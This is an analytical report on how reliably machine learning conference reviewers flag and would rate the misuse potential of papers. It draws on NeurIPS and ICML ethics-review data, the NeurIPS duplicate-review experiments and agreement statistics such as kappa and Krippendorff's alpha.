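# Can Conference Reviewers Reliably Judge the Misuse Potential of Machine Learning Papers?

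## What reviewers would be asked to judge

Machine learning (ML) researchers publish most of their work at large annual conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). These conferences review full papers, and an acceptance counts for about as much as a journal article does in other sciences. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, judge whether a paper is sound, clear, original and important. Some papers contain methods, data or code that someone could use for fraud, surveillance or attacks, and reviewers can tick a box to flag this concern. Neither conference asks them to rate how easily someone could misuse the work or how severe the misuse could be. Few studies have directly measured how well reviewers would agree on such ratings, so most of the evidence comes from similar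 tasks: scoring ordinary paper quality, ethics review at ML and security conferences, and screening risky research in the life sciences.

### How a conference reviews a paper

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions. It had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs and 56 ethics reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. The conference recruits ethics reviewers for their expertise in ethics, law, privacy or a similar field, to comment on papers that others have flagged.

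Each reviewer reads a handful of papers and fills in a form for each. The form in the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook has scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 to 6, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. It also has an ethics flag, a box that sends a paper to ethics review, but no scale for misuse. Ethics can still affect the overall score, because the two top scores require "no unaddressed ethical considerations" and the lowest score lists such considerations among its examples. A reviewer worried about misuse can therefore lower the score, tick the flag or do both, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether misuse affected it.

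The authors then reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and the area chair writes a recommendation. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across their group, and the program chairs, who run the process, make the final decision.

A reviewer who flags a paper on the ICML form also picks the kind of expertise it needs. ICML (2026) offers seven choices: discrimination and bias, "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", responsible research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, research integrity, and "other". Under the ICML (2026) instructions, the area chair can then drop the matter, settle it with the reviewers and authors, send the paper to ethics review, or pass an integrity problem to the program chairs. A paper sent to ethics review gets two ethics reviews. If those reviewers find a problem that no revision could fix, an ethics chair acts as a third reviewer, and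 the program chairs decide.

NeurIPS gives its ethics reviewers a similar, purely advisory role. The *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2024) asked them to confirm or reject the specific concern a reviewer had raised and to judge whether the authors had done enough about it. The latest call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) leaves acceptance and rejection to the main program committee, which rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

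The same call asks each ethics reviewer to review at most five papers. If ICML's 56 ethics reviewers each reviewed five, with two reviews per paper, they could cover 140 papers, or about 0.6 per cent of submissions. Rating every submission for misuse potential would therefore require ordinary reviewers or software.

### Misuse potential and its neighbours

Misuse potential is how likely someone is to use a paper's methods, data, code or findings to cause harm on purpose, and how severe that harm could be. Dual use is broader and covers any research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much research fits that description, so a yes-or-no question about dual use would be a poor way to sort papers by risk.

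The life sciences have a narrower term, dual use research of concern (DURC). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines it as life-science research that can be reasonably anticipated to yield knowledge or products that could be misapplied, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Under the policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with more than trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Earlier versions left less to judgement because they covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the U.S. health department's preparedness office.

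The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the DURC rules on 20 July 2026 with rules about "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The new policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. An ML conference therefore cannot simply adopt the biologists' rule, but it can learn from their experience applying it.

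Misuse potential is only one of the ethical problems a paper can raise. Suppose a team trains a face recognition system. Copying the results from another group would be misconduct. Collecting photographs without asking the people in them would be a problem of consent, and releasing a dataset that links faces to names would be a problem of privacy. If the system makes more mistakes on darker skin, it is biased and will do harm even when its operator has good intentions. The paper has misuse potential because a secret police force could take the published method, which works exactly as described, and use it to identify protesters. A careful reviewer might flag this paper under five of ICML's headings, and ICML's *Research Ethics* also lists, under legal compliance, the European Union's ban on AI systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping. A raw count of ethics flags is therefore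 a poor measure of misuse potential.

The NeurIPS paper checklist for authors, which *ARA* (2026) reprints, makes a related distinction among harm from technology that works as intended, harm from technology that gives wrong results, and harm from misuse. Its misuse category includes unintentional misuse, which the definition above excludes.

Voice cloning is a purer case of dual use. The same model that restores a patient's lost voice lets a fraudster impersonate the patient in a call to their family. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics asks researchers to say whether their approach could help with fraud or with the impersonation of public figures. Language-model agents that break into computer systems are another case. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed papers on such agents and found that 57 per cent acknowledged dual use, 15 per cent reported countermeasures, and half released their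 source code or prompts. Researchers in that field often see the danger themselves, but a reviewer could add a judgement of how serious it is.

Most submissions are much further from any harm. TMLR, the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, notes in its ethics guidelines that most papers offer general-purpose methods, and that real-world effects often build up over many papers, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. ICML tells its area chairs that they may dismiss a flag on a purely theoretical paper if its contribution could serve many other applications equally well. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, advise reviewers of language-technology papers that a sensitive topic, such as the detection of misinformation, does not by itself call for ethics review. They reserve review for an increased risk of harm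 "outside the current norms" of the field. Those norms change, so a reviewer who applies this standard could pass a voice-cloning paper because such papers are now common, while a colleague who thinks about fraud victims would rate its misuse potential high.

Reviewers may also differ on whether to rate the topic or what the paper adds to it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can manipulate the answers of AI search engines. It justifies publication partly on the ground that companies already sell this service, and it withholds the templates that would make copying easy. A reviewer who accepts the argument would give a low rating, since the paper gives manipulators little they cannot already buy. A reviewer who rates the topic would give a high one, though both may have read the paper correctly.

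Reviewers may also not read the material that matters most for judging misuse potential. NeurIPS does not require them to open the supplementary files, where authors put their code.

### Agreement, calibration, bias and validity

When people call a set of ratings "reliable", they often mean one of four things. Agreement is how often independent reviewers give the same paper the same rating. Calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a reviewer is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the judgements they make with 80 per cent confidence are correct. (The NeurIPS handbook uses "calibrate" differently, to mean keeping decisions consistent across area chairs.) Bias is a reviewer's steady lean in one direction, such as against a topic or a country. The most common form is a difference in strictness, where a reviewer rates everything higher or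 lower than others do. Validity is whether the rating matches the paper's actual danger.

Reviewers can agree without being accurate. Two computer-vision researchers might both rate a protein-design model as harmless because neither knows any biology, and both may be wrong. Reviewers can also rank papers in the same order without giving them the same scores, as when a strict reviewer rates every paper exactly one point above a colleague.

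Validity matters most and is the hardest to check. Misuse may happen years later, in secret, or never, so a conference has no set of correct ratings to compare with its reviewers' ratings. Agreement is easier to measure because it requires only a second reviewer. It also limits validity, since when two reviewers give the same paper conflicting ratings, at least one of them is wrong.

### Measuring agreement

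The percentage of papers on which two reviewers agree is a very misleading measure of reliability when the property they are judging is rare. If two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each marks only a few as having high misuse potential, they will agree on most of the papers even if they never mark the same one.

| | B marks it high | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it high | 1 | 2 | 3 |
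| A does not | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

They agree on 95 papers of 100. But 94 of those are papers that neither thought worrying. Kappa, the usual correction, discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.95, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if A and B each marked papers at random at their own rates. They would both mark a given paper with probability 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0012 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9312, so $p_e$ is 0.9324. Kappa is then 0.0176 / 0.0676, or about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If A and B had still disagreed on five papers but each marked about half the pile, kappa would have been 0.90.

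A reviewer who never marks anything would agree with A on 97 papers, two more than B does, but would have a kappa of 0.

The same effect appears in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on whether the dog was fit for breeding in 53 cases. Kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that passes and fails were about equal, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that with a very lopsided split, kappa can even be negative when the raters agree on most cases.

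Some statisticians treat this as a defect of kappa and prefer an adjusted version that does not account for how rare the property is. For A and B the adjusted figure is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. I think most organisers would find this adjustment wrong for misuse, because the rare papers are the ones they are looking for.

Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each answer. A and B reach 97 per cent agreement on "not high" ratings but 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 5), or 29 per cent, on "high" ratings, which is the figure a conference should care about.

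Kappa suits two raters and a yes-or-no answer. For a numerical scale, the usual measure is single-rater reliability, or the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between papers rather than between raters. If the ratings have a variance of 4, and real differences between papers account for 1 of it, single-rater reliability is 0.25. Averaging partly cancels the raters' noise, so the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of 0.5. A published figure can refer to one rater or to an average, and only the single-rater figure shows how reliable one reviewer's rating is. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists' work in Germany, applies a common set of labels to the coefficient: poor below 0.40, fair up to 0.59, good up to 0.74, and excellent from 0.75.

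Krippendorff's alpha fits a conference better than kappa does. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that alpha works with any number of raters and can weigh disagreements by size, so that a 1 against a 4 counts for more than a 3 against a 4. Alpha also handles missing ratings, which matters when each paper is rated by a different few reviewers. Its weakness, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it does not separate systematic bias from random error. A low alpha could come from strict and lenient reviewers who rank papers identically, or from reviewers who see different dangers, and these problems have different remedies.

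By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as reliable, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture* applies these thresholds to people's judgements of how others stand up from a chair, and advises caution where most ratings fall into a few categories, as misuse ratings almost certainly would. Kowalska and colleagues call the corresponding cut-offs for kappa somewhat arbitrary. None of these thresholds takes account of what happens to a paper after it is rated.

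### What a rating would be for

Advice requires the least reliability from reviewers. A reviewer might tell the authors that their voice-cloning model could help fraudsters and suggest a safeguard, and the authors can take the suggestion or argue with it. If the concern is a false alarm, they only have to write a paragraph in response. Low agreement between reviewers matters little here, because a concern that only one reviewer in four would have raised may still be a good one.

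Reviewers' judgments need to be more reliable if the conference uses them to set conditions on acceptance. If it asks authors to withhold model weights or release code only to vetted users, other researchers can't check the work, and a similar paper with more lenient reviewers faces no such demand. Reviewers would also have to agree on what the danger is, because two people can both rate a paper's misuse potential 4 out of 5 for reasons that call for different safeguards.

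Rejection requires the most reliable ratings. If A's ratings alone decided, three of the 100 papers would be rejected, and if B's did, four would. Only one paper is on both lists, so the outcome for the other five would depend on which reviewer they were assigned. ICML already takes more care with these decisions, adding a third reviewer for problems that can't be fixed and leaving the final decision to the program chairs. Rejection may also have little benefit. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers publicly before and during review, so anyone who wants a method may already have it by the time a reviewer rates it as dangerous.

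## How well reviewers pick out papers that need a closer look

A conference's ethics reviewers can read only a small share of submissions, so organisers must first choose which papers will get a careful judgement of misuse potential. NeurIPS and ICML rely mainly on ordinary reviewers to flag papers for ethics review. A flag is a cruder judgement than a rating, but there are many flags to study, with more than 2,000 papers flagged at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024. In 2021, two separate sets of NeurIPS reviewers read several hundred of the same papers and rarely flagged the same ones.

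### The flagging record at NeurIPS

NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020 and expanded it in 2021, when reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). Some of the later totals include papers from the conference's separate datasets and benchmarks track. The last column counts papers that reviewers flagged under "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", the heading closest to misuse.

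| Year and tracks | Submissions | Flagged | Share flagged | Harmful applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 52 |
| 2022, main | 10,411 | 362 or 419 | 3.5% or 4.0% | 47 |
| 2023, main | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% | 76 |
| 2022, both | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | – |
| 2023, both | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | – |
| 2024, both | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | – |

Two posts give different counts of the papers flagged in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) reported 362 and 112 in a table marked preliminary. Neither post explains the difference. Counting some papers under a different track can't account for all of it, because the totals also differ (500 and 474).

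The 2024 row comes from the NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet and shows that the flag rate rose by almost half in a year. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 21,575 submissions and 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers. For 2026 there is only the NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers, which went out in May, about two months before ethics review began. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), the 2023 program chairs of ICLR, another large ML conference, reported screening 190 flagged papers.

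Rising submissions explain part of the growth in flagged papers at NeurIPS, but the share of papers flagged also rose. Reviewers may have become more alert to ethics, or the spread of language models may have given them more to object to. The flag rate doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how many dangerous papers a conference receives.

Most flags have little to do with misuse. Harmful applications accounted for 20 per cent of flagged main-track papers in 2021, 13 per cent in 2022 (on the lower total) and 19 per cent in 2023. NeurIPS reported 21 per cent for 2023, apparently because it divided that year's counts by the previous year's total. About one in 200 of all main-track submissions were flagged for harmful applications. This figure only roughly measures concern about misuse, because the category includes systems that cause unintended harm, and a reviewer worried about a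 stalking tool might well have ticked "Privacy and Security" instead.

### The same papers, flagged twice

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. As program chairs, they picked 10 per cent of submissions at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They made a copy of each paper and split its reviewers at random between the original and the copy. The two area chairs answered to different senior area chairs, and nobody on either committee knew that the other existed. Authors learned of the duplication just before the first reviews were released. Excluding papers that were withdrawn early or rejected for breaking submission rules, 882 papers had two independent sets of reviews.

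The committees for the originals flagged 23 papers, and the committees for the copies flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists. That leaves 20 papers that only the first set flagged, 19 that only the second set flagged, and 840 that neither did. Raw agreement is (3 + 840) / 882, or 95.6 per cent, which sounds excellent and comes almost entirely from the papers that nobody flagged. If both sets had flagged at random at their own rates, they would have shared 23 × 22 / 882, or 0.57 papers. The correction for chance is then

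$$p_e = \frac{23}{882}\cdot\frac{22}{882} + \frac{859}{882}\cdot\frac{860}{882} \approx 0.9503, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.9558 - 0.9503}{1 - 0.9503} \approx 0.11$$

Reviewers agreed somewhat more often than chance would predict. The two committees flagged three of the same papers, about five times as many as random flagging would produce, and luck alone would give three or more only about one time in fifty. But a paper flagged by one committee had about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other, which is the more useful figure for an organiser. The sample is also small, though agreement would still have been poor with one shared paper (kappa 0.02) or six (kappa 0.25).

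Individual reviewers must agree even less than committees, since nearly every committee here has at least three reviewers. Bengio and colleagues found that 97 per cent of flagged papers across the whole conference were flagged by a single reviewer, and only eight of the 9,122 papers were flagged by more than one. If every paper had exactly three reviewers, each flagging at random at the observed rate of 1 per cent, about three papers would have drawn two flags. Also assuming three reviewers per paper, kappa between two individual reviewers is roughly 0.02. These figures may slightly understate agreement, since a reviewer who joins a discussion and sees that a colleague has already ticked the box has no reason to tick it again.

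None of this measures agreement on misuse. At the 2021 proportions, only four or five of each set's flags would have concerned harmful applications, and Beygelzimer and colleagues did not break the overlap down by type of concern. Reviewers might agree more on misuse than on other concerns if dangerous papers stand out. They might also agree less, because judging misuse requires imagining what a stranger could do with the code, whereas a reviewer can check the paper for a missing consent procedure.

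### How many papers deserved a flag

Two lists with a small overlap allow a rough estimate of how many papers should have been on them. Biologists count fish in a lake this way: they catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If 13 per cent of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably took about 13 per cent of the fish in the lake. Treat one set of flags as the first catch and the other as the second, and the estimated number of papers deserving a flag is

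$$\hat{N} = \frac{23 \times 22}{3} \approx 169$$

If 19 per cent of the 882 papers needed a closer look, each set of committees would have missed almost nine in ten of those papers.

The estimate is unreliable because it assumes that every flag was correct, and many weren't. False flags push it up because two committees seldom wrongly flag the same paper, so these flags lengthen both lists but add little to the overlap. Of the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers read in 2021, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent. Removing that share from both lists, and assuming that the three shared papers were genuine, lowers the estimate to 15 × 14 / 3, or 70. Also removing the papers on which the ethics reviewers disagreed leaves about nine on each list, for an estimate of 27.

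The method also assumes that all deserving papers are equally easy to spot. When they aren't, the error runs the other way and the estimate is too low. Suppose there were 10 blatant cases, such as face recognition for police, and 300 subtle ones, and each set of committees had a 50 per cent chance of flagging each blatant case and a 3 per cent chance of flagging each subtle one. Each set would flag about 14 papers. On average, between two and three papers would be flagged by both sets, nearly all of them blatant, and the formula would estimate about 71 deserving papers when there were actually 310.

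The two sets of reviewers flagged only three papers in common, and an estimate based on that overlap could be too high or too low by an unknown amount. The total number of papers needing a closer look could be almost anything from a few dozen to several hundred. Whatever the total, the two sets flagged 42 different papers between them, and either set alone would have found only a little over half of those.

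### False flags and missed papers

The best counts of false flags come from the ethics chairs who checked them. Reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers in 2022, 115 of them without naming an area of concern. The chairs went through those 115 by hand, and Luccioni and colleagues report that 103 had no apparent ethical issue. That is about a quarter of all main-track flags, and it is a minimum because it leaves out flags that named an area. In the datasets track, 50 of 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. Of the other 31, the chairs classed 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

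Some false flags in 2021 came from the form, which listed plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue although plagiarism was outside the scope of ethics review. Others came from reviewers who simply didn't like the paper.

Language technology conferences have had similar trouble. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main ones, and reviewers for its 2024 conference flagged 391 papers. Ethics chairs identified 75 of these, about one in five, as needing a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). Of the 56 papers whose reviews led to a recommendation, the committee found no issues in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. So most of the papers reviewers flagged didn't need a full review, but nearly all of those that the chairs selected and the committee ruled on had a problem.

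Some of the flags that chairs set aside point to real problems, so calling them false is a little harsh. Alikhani and Prabhakaran tell reviewers not to send a paper to full ethics review just because of a copyright, consent or transparency problem, since the reviewer has already found the problem and can ask the authors to fix it. Such a flag still wastes an ethics reviewer's time.

Missed papers are harder to count because nobody reads through all the unflagged papers to find them, but searches at NeurIPS found some. Late in the 2021 review process, the chairs searched all submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. The 2022 chairs ran a similar search, using terms such as "surveillance"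 and "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear ethical issues that no reviewer had raised. The chairs did not publish the number of missed papers they found in either year.

Reviewers' failure to flag papers on surveillance and voice generation matters more for misuse than their failure to flag withdrawn datasets. A reviewer can overlook a withdrawn dataset because they don't know its history, but surveillance and voice generation are among the most familiar misuse topics in ML. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) expects ordinary reviewers to leave some papers unflagged even where a separate ethics committee exists. It notes that reviewers may lack the qualifications to assess ethics or may not want to spend the time.

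### Why most flags on rare hazards are wrong

Even much better reviewers would produce mostly false flags, because hazardous papers are rare. Suppose 200 of a conference's 20,000 submissions (1 per cent) are hazardous enough to need a closer look, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those and wrongly flag 3 per cent of the rest. They would flag 120 hazardous papers and 594 others. The rates are invented, but the total flagged, 3.6 per cent of submissions, is close to the share flagged at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023.

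| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not hazardous | 594 | 19,206 | 19,800 |
| Total | 714 | 19,286 | 20,000 |

In this example, 120 of the 714 flags are right, or about one in six. The reviewers judge about 97 per cent of the harmless papers correctly, but there are so many harmless papers that the 3 per cent they wrongly flag outnumber the hazardous ones.

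The share of flags that are correct depends more on the rate of false flags than on the catch rate. If reviewers caught 90 per cent of hazardous papers with the same rate of false flags, a little under one flag in four would be correct. If they still caught 60 per cent but wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless papers, three flags in eight would be correct. If hazardous papers made up 0.1 per cent of submissions instead of 1 per cent, only about one flag in fifty would be correct at the original rates.

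A catch rate of 60 per cent is also optimistic. The duplicate experiment suggests 13 per cent if every flag was correct, and about a third if all the flags that ethics reviewers doubted are excluded. At one third, reviewers would catch 67 of the 200 hazardous papers, and one flag in ten would be correct. Both estimates cover every kind of ethical problem. Reviewers may notice seriously dangerous papers more often than average ethical lapses, but the surveillance papers are a reason to doubt that the difference is large.

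Flags can still be useful when only one in six is right. In the example, a random paper has a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous, and a flagged one has a 17 per cent chance. A chair who spends five minutes on each of the 714 flagged papers can check them all in about 60 hours. But a flag is far too weak to justify any consequence for the authors before a second person has looked at the paper. Reviewers also miss 80 of the 200 hazardous papers, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that a paper is safe.

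### What might improve the flags

Luccioni and colleagues suggested asking reviewers to explain their flags after 2022, when the form gave them no way to add reasons beyond the listed categories. In 2023 NeurIPS began to require main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern. This eliminated blank flags, but the number of flagged papers rose from 362 to 395. Reviewers also ticked about 1.5 boxes per flagged paper, up from 0.9 the year before, partly because they could no longer leave the area blank and partly because the form had gained a new box. Ticking a box takes less thought than writing a sentence, and some reviewers who would have left the area blank in 2022 probably just picked something in 2023. Some of the rise in papers flagged for harmful applications, from 47 to 76, may therefore come from the form.

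Requiring reviewers to explain a flag does not always produce an explanation. ACL's shared review system requires a written justification with every flag, but Alikhani and Prabhakaran report that "a huge majority" of flagged papers came with the field empty or filled with something like "N/A" or "No ethical concerns". Reviewers who wrote "No ethical concerns" had presumably misread the box. On ICML's 2026 form, as reproduced by Kim and colleagues, the flag, the area of expertise and the explanation are all optional.

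Having a person follow up on unexplained flags did work. At the 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, the ethics chairs wrote to reviewers who had flagged a paper without a reason and asked them to give one or untick the box. NAACL (2021) reports that this first pass cut the number of flagged papers from 156 to 113. It took some of the chairs' time, but much less than two ethics reviews for each of the 43 dropped papers would have taken. The review form can also require a reason. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reprints a NeurIPS-style question that has the reviewer pick either "No ethics review needed" or one named area. Reviewers therefore can't flag a paper without saying roughly why, but a reviewer with two concerns has to leave one out.

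The people who run ethics review keep asking for examples to guide reviewers, and examples take little effort to provide. Alikhani and Prabhakaran drew theirs from papers that had been flagged unnecessarily. They tell reviewers not to request a full review because a paper lacks an ethics section, or merely because it uses human annotators or a dataset or has a medical or legal application. It's difficult to tell whether this advice, published in February 2024, changed anything. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* has counts for the surrounding years.

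| Conference | Flagged | Received ethics review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 29% |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 14% |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 20% |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 59% |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 50% |

Some of the jump in the last two rows may be progress, but the ACL 2025 chairs evidently also let more papers through to full review, which would raise the share even if reviewers flagged exactly as before. Ethics reviewers that year found no real issue in 24 papers and only minor ones in 68, whereas in 2024 just one reviewed paper had no issue at all. All these conferences also had different chairs. To find out whether examples help, an organiser would have to show them to a random half of the reviewers and compare the flags.

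Keyword searches can flag papers without relying on reviewers. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs search systematically and early, so that papers on known problem topics go to ethics review automatically. Searching for a withdrawn dataset by name is very reliable, since a paper that uses Tiny Images has to mention it. Searching by topic is less reliable. A paper that tracks pedestrians from one camera to the next may never contain the word "surveillance", and one that warns against surveillance will contain it many times. Keyword lists also miss new kinds of misuse that nobody has thought to include.

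Adding a keyword search to reviewers' flags would catch more hazardous papers but also flag more harmless ones. Suppose the keywords match half of the 200 hazardous papers and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, independently of what reviewers notice. Together, the two screens would catch 160 hazardous papers instead of 120. The number of flagged papers would grow from 714 to about 1,714, and one in eleven of them would be hazardous. Whether catching 40 more hazardous papers is worth skimming another 1,000 depends on how bad the hazards are and who does the skimming. A language model might do some of it.

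Asking every reviewer screening questions about every paper is a more direct way to catch papers that reviewers would otherwise miss. For NAACL 2021, the chairs published a set of ethics questions a month before the submission deadline, with specific guidance on new datasets, applications, research on identity characteristics and heavy use of computing. Reviewers had to consider these questions and say whether the ethics committee should see each paper, with a brief reason. They flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8 per cent. That is more than twice the NeurIPS rate for the same year, and still about twice after the chairs removed spurious flags. The comparison is loose, since the two conferences attract different papers and language researchers had been arguing about ethics for some time.

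NAACL's reviewers had a list of specific things to consider before they answered, which probably helped more than requiring everyone to answer. The 2021 NeurIPS form also required every reviewer to say whether the paper should go to ethics review, and that form produced the lone flags and the overlap of three. No conference in this record gave its reviewers such a list for misuse. A question like "Could someone use the released code to impersonate a real person?" would at least make a reviewer of a voice-cloning paper consider fraud, whereas a general box for ethical issues might not.

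## How much agreement to expect from ordinary reviewers

Conferences choose reviewers for their ability to judge research quality, and reviewers score every paper they receive on it. Flagging a paper for ethics review is a side task that most reviewers never perform. Agreement on quality is therefore the best available benchmark for how much reviewers would agree if they all had to rate misuse potential. Researchers have measured agreement on quality at conferences, journals and funding agencies, and it is low almost everywhere. Applying their figures to misuse potential is an inference, because judging danger is different from judging quality.

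### The NeurIPS experiments

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014 and sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions through two separate committees. They split the reviewers into two groups at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that each group covered the necessary expertise. Authors had to reply to both sets of reviews. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which also produced the two lists of ethics flags, repeated this with 882 papers.

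| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees' agreement was clearly better than chance, but only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, so a rerun with new reviewers would have replaced about half the conference programme. The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement because they count as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent.

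Many of the papers on which the two committees disagreed were close calls. For *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues showed these papers' area chairs what the other committee had written. The chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48 per cent of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee was right in 7 per cent. These percentages are rough because few chairs replied. Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

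Agreement was much worse on the papers that the committees liked best. One committee recommended 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists (a kappa of 0.08). The ethics flags had almost the same pattern. Picking papers for talks also involves guessing what will interest a broad audience, so it is probably more subjective than deciding on acceptance. Even so, an organiser who wants reviewers to pick out the most dangerous 3 per cent of submissions should expect an overlap closer to the one for talks and spotlights than to the one for accepted papers.

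### From committees to single reviewers

Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts. Opinion shared by a paper's reviewers accounted for 1.28, differences in strictness between reviewers for 0.24, and each reviewer's individual opinion of a paper for 1.27. After removing the differences in strictness, half of the remaining variance was opinion that the other reviewers didn't share. The claim that half of a NeurIPS score is subjective comes from this result, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.5.

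That figure is probably too high, and the committees' own scores show why. Suppose a single reviewer's rating has reliability $r$, so that a share $r$ of its variance comes from the paper and $1-r$ from the reviewer. Averaging $k$ independent reviewers leaves the paper's part alone and divides the reviewers' part by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

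This is the Spearman-Brown formula. $R_k$ is also the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of $k$ reviewers. With $r = 0.5$ and three reviewers per committee, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of the two 2014 committees, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence found 0.55 consistent with their model's 0.50, but 0.50 is the predicted correlation between two individual reviewers. With three reviewers per committee, a correlation of 0.55 implies a single-rater reliability of 0.29.

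Reviewers who discuss a paper may move towards each other's scores, so members of one committee would agree more than two unconnected reviewers would. Huang (2026) makes this point about ICLR scores in *The Review Lottery*. Huang also does the backward calculation for NeurIPS 2021 and gets 0.26 if each paper had four reviewers, which public data suggest was the usual number, and 0.32 if it had three.

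Huang counts the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would reach a different decision. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs say growth has made reviewing noisier, but they report no duplicate reviews. The randomised experiments of 2026 concern the use of language models in reviewing. NeurIPS is comparing reviewers who work alone with reviewers who can consult a model, and ICML's *LLM Policy* describes a random split between two sets of rules on using one.

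More recent evidence has to come from ordinary reviews, which ICLR publishes. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analysed the ratings that reviewers gave before discussing papers with authors or each other. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper was 0.245 for the 2023 conference, 0.193 for 2025 and 0.156 for 2027, whose first reviews appeared in autumn 2026. Part of the last drop may be due to a change in the review form, which had gone from six rating levels to four.

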